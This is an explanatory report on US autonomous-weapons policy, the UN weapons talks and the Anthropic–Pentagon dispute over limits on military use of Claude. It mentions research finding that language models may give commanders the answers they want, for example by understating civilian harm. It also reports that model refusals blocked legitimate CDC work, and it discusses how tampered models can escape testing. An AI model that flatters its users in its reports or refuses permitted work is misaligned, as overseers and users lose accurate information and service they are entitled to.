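The directive's vaguest word is "appropriate", which its glossary of 17 terms leaves out, though it includes "failure" and "target selection". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up an ambiguity that dates from 2012, and the Arms Control Association, a US research group, also noted the omission. The US government argues that no single level of judgement suits every weapon. This is fair, since a ship's gun firing at missiles needs a different rule from a drone over a town. But outsiders can hardly show that the Pentagon has broken such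 a flexible rule unless they know what it required for a particular weapon. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about this, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The directive is firmer about limits on where and when a weapon operates. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. If the commander gave the drone an hour and two square kilometres around the warehouse, it shouldn't chase a launcher into the next town.

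These rules apply only to the Pentagon. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that they don't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy.

### Which weapons need senior approval?

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires three senior officials to approve many of them before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for development and the under secretary for acquisition for fielding. They check, among other things, that the designers have accounted for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, they also need a completed legal review and evidence from realistic tests.

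Much depends on how officials classify a weapon. The table applies the directive's definitions to some examples.

| System | Probable classification | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that follows a lorry its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone sent to attack the three launchers now parked behind the warehouse | Semi-autonomous, because a person chose this group | No |
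| A drone sent to attack any launcher it finds in the next hour | Autonomous | Yes |
| A Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship while the crew watches | Autonomous, but exempt as a defence | No |
| A supervised gun defending an uncrewed vessel | Autonomous, but exempt as a defence | No |
| Maven | Not a weapon, so outside the directive | No |

A weapon stays in the semi-autonomous category if its operator selects a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but not if the operator selects a general class, such as every tank of one model. The directive also treats some missiles that find their targets after launch as semi-autonomous, provided their crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the missile will detect only the targets they chose. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous in a unit that follows these procedures and autonomous in one that follows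 them less carefully.

The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would have been hard to classify under these rules. Its operators reportedly chose the petrol station and let its software choose a tank or pump there. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the station's tanks and pumps were a specific target group, so a similar American drone would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior approval.

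The exemption for defences covers only systems that an operator supervises and that attack "materiel", meaning equipment, including aircraft with people on board. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, like the one that shot down an F/A-18 in 2003, would therefore probably still be exempt.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review. The waiver clause sets no time limit and does not require the public to be informed. The rule on human judgement still applies, as does the armed services' separate duty to review each weapon's legality.

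The directive accepts some risk of mistaken attacks. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. A ban would instead rest on the view that some decisions should stay with people even if a machine would make them more accurately.

### The revision ordered in 2026

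NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarising a Washington Post article.

The White House instructed that the update should ensure the adoption of AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". The instruction doesn't mention human judgement or senior approval. A weapon that picks its own targets can respect the chain of command if a commander authorised it to pick them. The Pentagon could therefore keep or loosen the rule on human judgement and still comply with the memorandum.

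In his letter a week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

### Why the directive doesn't cover Maven

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven recommends targets but doesn't attack them, so the directive doesn't cover it. The law of war and the Pentagon's general AI principles still apply to it.

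The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that identifies possible targets, shows them to an operator or ranks those already selected. Oddly, the exclusion means that a target-recognition program built into an armed drone must have realistic testing and a display that operators can readily understand, but the directive requires neither when the same program supplies a headquarters with 1,000 proposed targets.

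In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame this gap on the assumption that software preserves human judgement as long as it doesn't carry out the attack. They warn that the software can narrow the options before anyone starts to choose. A language model might also give commanders the answers they want, for example by understating civilian harm that would complicate a mission. Researchers have observed this tendency in experiments with advanced models, but the memo gives no example from a real operation.

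Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision-support systems. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack in which AI proposed the target or recommended lethal force. Staff would carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon would keep logs and readable records of the software's reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they already review weapons.

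The logs look like the most useful of these measures, because they could help investigators reconstruct what staff saw before a strike like the one at Minab. Naming an accountable person could encourage care, but it could also create someone to blame who never had time to check. Reviewing every target at every stage would take a lot of work. If each of the six phases took ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would need

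1,000 × 6 × 10 ÷ 60 = 1,000 hours

or 50 hours for 20 people. That is manageable before a war whose starting date the attacker chooses, but much harder once the headquarters is attacking hundreds of new targets a day.

Another possible fix is to change the definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS proposes including command software that orders drones to attack, which would cover cases in which commanders had delegated the decision to the software. The change would not cover Maven as US officials describe it, because a person still approves each target. Noah Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

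Counting every program that contributes to an attack as a weapon would be too broad, because three senior officials would then have to approve weather software. Rules that applied only to software that proposes particular people or places for attack would cover Maven and Lavender but not weather software.

### What the congressional watchdog found

The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, under which AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon applies these principles in its Responsible AI programme. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February.

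*GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one project each. Four of the ten said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, the six priority areas through which the Pentagon puts its principles into practice. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, NPR, 2026) reports that the projects included weapons for recognising targets and countering camouflage.

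Ten projects are less than 3 per cent of 378, so the survey can't show how common these gaps are. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share between about 12 and 74 per cent. A missing requirement also doesn't prove that a project is unsafe, since its engineers may test it thoroughly even though the project's own requirements don't oblige them to.

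The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. It belongs to the Pentagon's digital and AI office, which under Directive 3000.09 must also monitor AI in autonomous weapons and issue guidance on testing it. Since August 2025 the head of that larger office has reported to the under secretary for research rather than directly to the deputy defence secretary. GAO recommended that the digital and AI office address its staffing needs and set out members' roles and how often they meet in the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI.

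The Pentagon has also redefined "Responsible AI". Under its January 2026 strategy, the term includes using models free from company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. A project could therefore comply with the current definition while dropping a limit that the model's maker set.

### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Committee members may therefore know much more than the public about how the Pentagon applies the directive.

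The act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way to assess AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want Congress to fund more testing in the meantime, because the armed forces already use these models. GAO suggests that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

None of these measures sets a minimum level of human involvement in an ordinary airstrike. In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee advanced a plan for an autonomous warfare command, but the plan concerns who is in charge of such weapons and who buys them. ARI's five-second pause would regulate the decision itself, but it is only a proposal.

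### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair developed a draft known as the rolling text. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported it as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

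The experts finished their work in Geneva that month. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that, as the last day began, diplomats doubted they would reach agreement because of US and Russian opposition. The group did adopt a report, but only after American and Russian diplomats had cut several safeguards from it, according to the Washington Post investigation that Xinhua summarised. The investigation drew on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks.

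The deleted passages had called for weapons to work predictably and reliably, and for users to consider ethics. Another deleted passage would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports this deletion, citing the Post's article. The changes came in a meeting that excluded outside observers, with the UN's cameras off. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

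If the clause requiring a person to review each target meant every individual target, it would have ruled out any weapon that selects and attacks without further human action. If it meant only types of target, such as radars, weapons like the Harpy could have remained in use.

The Post noted that several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of Directive 3000.09. A government can consistently support a safeguard at home and oppose it in a treaty, because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive but not a treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the final report left out much of the experts' progress, but still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

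The decision fell to the convention's Review Conference in November. A clear majority of states backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

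Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On Friday afternoon the delegates were discussing negotiations on a "framework protocol". By about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

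Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition, as Løvold does, while the Guardian stresses Russia's objections. Russia's part in the last hours is better documented than America's. Its chief delegate reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

The agreed wording goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. It still doesn't commit anyone to binding rules, and Russia or the United States can block them later. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one, leaving some of the main developers of autonomous weapons free to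 keep developing them.

### How far apart are the main positions?

| | Binding new rules? | What they would require |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Resisted a mandate to negotiate them | Human judgement that varies with the weapon and situation |
| Russia | Opposed even the word "negotiate" | Compliance with existing law, with each state choosing its own form of control |
| China | Supported a narrow ban in a 2022 paper | No weapons that run entirely without people and that nobody can stop |
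| States seeking a treaty | Yes, by 2028 or sooner | Bans on some weapons, and human control over the rest |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Yes, since 2021 | Bans on unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and strict limits on others |

China's 2022 proposal to the expert group would have banned very little. It covered only weapons that were lethal, worked without people throughout their mission, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and changed their own behaviour in unexpected ways. An armed force could have avoided the ban by fitting an off switch. Løvold names only Russia and the United States as having weakened the text in November.

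The Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, would go much further. It would ban a drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself, however accurately it identified them. It would allow weapons that attack only objects, but would limit their targets, where and for how long they are used, and the number of attacks. A person would also have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time. A Phalanx gun on a ship at sea could probably meet those conditions, but a drone searching for lorries on a civilian road probably could not.

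### Wider talks on military AI

A treaty on autonomous weapons might still leave decision-support systems without specific rules. In June 2026, following a General Assembly resolution, the UN held informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI more generally. States could raise concerns there but could not adopt binding rules.

Human Rights Watch proposed an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. Applied strictly, this would stop staff from using Maven to propose targets, but it could still allow them to use it to flag a possible school on an existing list, since that check helps them remove targets. States would have to make this distinction explicit, or a moratorium could also remove a protection for civilians.

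The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, already covers decision-support systems because it applies to military AI in general. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses, for testing throughout a system's life, and for training that helps users understand its limits and resist automation bias. It does not require a person to approve each attack. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version countries endorsed later that year left this out.

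Human Rights Watch objects that declarations of this kind rely on abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing legal duties. The Political Declaration is also voluntary and has no inspectors. A country could endorse its advice on automation bias and still give an officer 20 seconds to check a name, without penalty under the declaration.

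## Can AI companies limit how militaries use their models?

A company's contracts can include conditions that governments have failed to agree on in a treaty. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the terms for Pentagon work always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. Anthropic refused and lost the Pentagon's business.

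### What Anthropic refused, and why

The fullest public record of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin quotes emails and statements from both. In autumn 2025 the two began discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must first remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and it agreed to remove all but two of the remaining restrictions.

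Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to mass surveillance partly because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. In January he told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including the ways they can fail, and not from doubts about its military expertise.

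In experiments with simulated crises, the same model often gave different answers to the same question, which is some independent support for caution. But an objection based on reliability applies only to current models, and more reliable ones could remove it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that none would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

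Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

### Why Claude was still running during the Iran campaign

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and told the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

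The campaign against Iran began the next day, so Claude could still be used in Maven under the same orders that banned it. A Pentagon memorandum of 5 March then gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Claude.

The move took slightly longer. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who had negotiated with Amodei, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He gave no date for Maven's switch, so it is unclear how far into the campaign it used Claude. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational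 impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir builds Maven, so he was in a position to know, but he also had a commercial reason to say the change went smoothly.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon acted against Anthropic under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
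|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reasoning | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and the company did not meet the law's definition of a risk | The Pentagon had enough evidence that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk |

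The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he called Anthropic a hostile party, yet two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

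The appeals court in Washington gave the government more deference. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court upheld the exclusion, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

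On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former US officials from both parties warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

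The petition was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though so few cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Unless the full court intervenes, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

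Neither case can restore Anthropic's limits. Both concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, and Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### What other suppliers accepted

In a memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break with Anthropic. By September, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were available in Maven. Michael told reporters that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

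OpenAI's deal also reportedly included a technical "safety layer". In an internal memo leaked to the news site The Information, Amodei called this "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won the business his company was losing, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works. The January memorandum shows what the Pentagon demands from OpenAI, Google, xAI and other suppliers, but not the exact wording of their contracts or whether any of them won further limits.

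If Claude controlled a drone sent to circle the warehouse and attack any launcher it found, Anthropic's terms would forbid the mission even if it was lawful and senior officials had approved the weapon. An "any lawful use" clause would allow it, on the US government's reading of the law. A supplier could instead ask the Pentagon to promise to follow its own policy on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite that policy without asking the supplier.

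Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. Employee protests had earlier led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, but this limited only what Google did, because Palantir took over the work.

### What a supplier can see and stop

Anthropic had very little power to enforce its usage policy for the Pentagon, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found was "purely contractual". The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down the model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything.

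The table sets out what the main methods could achieve on a classified network.

| Method | What the supplier could learn | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nothing, unless someone reports a breach | Uses that officials recognise as breaches and choose to avoid |
| Trained refusals | Nothing, if records of refusals stay on the network | Requests whose wording reveals a forbidden purpose |
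| Running the model only on the supplier's servers | Prompts and patterns of use, if the government lets the supplier read them | Use aboard a drone without a radio link, and any use after the supplier cuts access |
| Security-cleared staff | Whatever officers show them | Little directly, though they can object |

Contract terms still have some value when a supplier cannot check compliance. Government lawyers read contracts, and many officials will avoid an obvious breach.

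Refusals are built into the model, so they work even on a network the supplier cannot reach. They can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Refusals are particularly poor at enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons. If a model is given ten images and asked "Which of these is a launcher?", its input usually doesn't indicate whether the answer will go to an analyst or straight to a missile.

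A supplier has more control if it runs the servers that host the model. A drone that has lost its link cannot use a model in a distant data centre, so this arrangement would keep the model out of weapons that work without a link, which are the ones jamming makes most attractive. Command software at a headquarters could still use the model to choose targets and send orders to drones that have a link. On a classified network, the servers would have to be inside a secure system, where the government could restrict what the supplier sees. The supplier's strongest power is to cut off access, but Trump's June memorandum would require government approval for that.

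People may notice uses of a model that software doesn't report. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to that use, but Michael still cited the questioning in his memorandum as evidence of a hostile attitude. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that even asking how the military uses their models is risky.

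The government first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude down or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no means of doing so, the government focused on the risk that the company would tamper with a future version. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but tests can miss rare behaviour. If a tampered model misbehaved on one prompt in 10,000 and testers tried 5,000 typical prompts, the chance that they would see nothing wrong is

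(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

or 61 per cent. The risk is real, but it applies to every supplier, and to accidental faults as well as sabotage. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. What remained was its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

### Who should set the limits?

The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, that commanders face uncertainty if an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The best evidence for this worry is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them "in real time" for permission to make an exception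 to a limit. A ship's crew with six seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operational decisions.

A company that won't sell its product for one purpose is not commanding the army, because the government can buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. A supplier's limit constrains an elected government less when more of its competitors can do the work. If only one company has a good enough model, its limit amounts to a veto. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model. The Pentagon's remedy of buying several also reduces each supplier's bargaining power.

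AI companies' knowledge of their models is a good reason to listen to them, but not to let them decide alone how militaries use those models. Anthropic has seen how Claude fails across many tasks, while the Pentagon knows its weapons and the conditions in which it would use them. A contract could bar a model from autonomous weapons until it passes tests that both sides have designed. This would fit Anthropic's argument about reliability better than a permanent ban would, but it would not satisfy people who think machines should never make lethal decisions, however accurate they become.

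Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare also covered little of what militaries currently do with AI. The drones that recognise targets in Ukraine mostly use small image-recognition programs, not large language models. In the terms used earlier, the limit addressed delegation but not erosion. It allowed Claude to help staff prepare targets in Iran because a person would approve each strike, however brief that person's review. A supplier that wanted to address hurried approval could ask for a minimum review time for each target. It would then need the Pentagon's logs, or an inspector with access to them, to check compliance.
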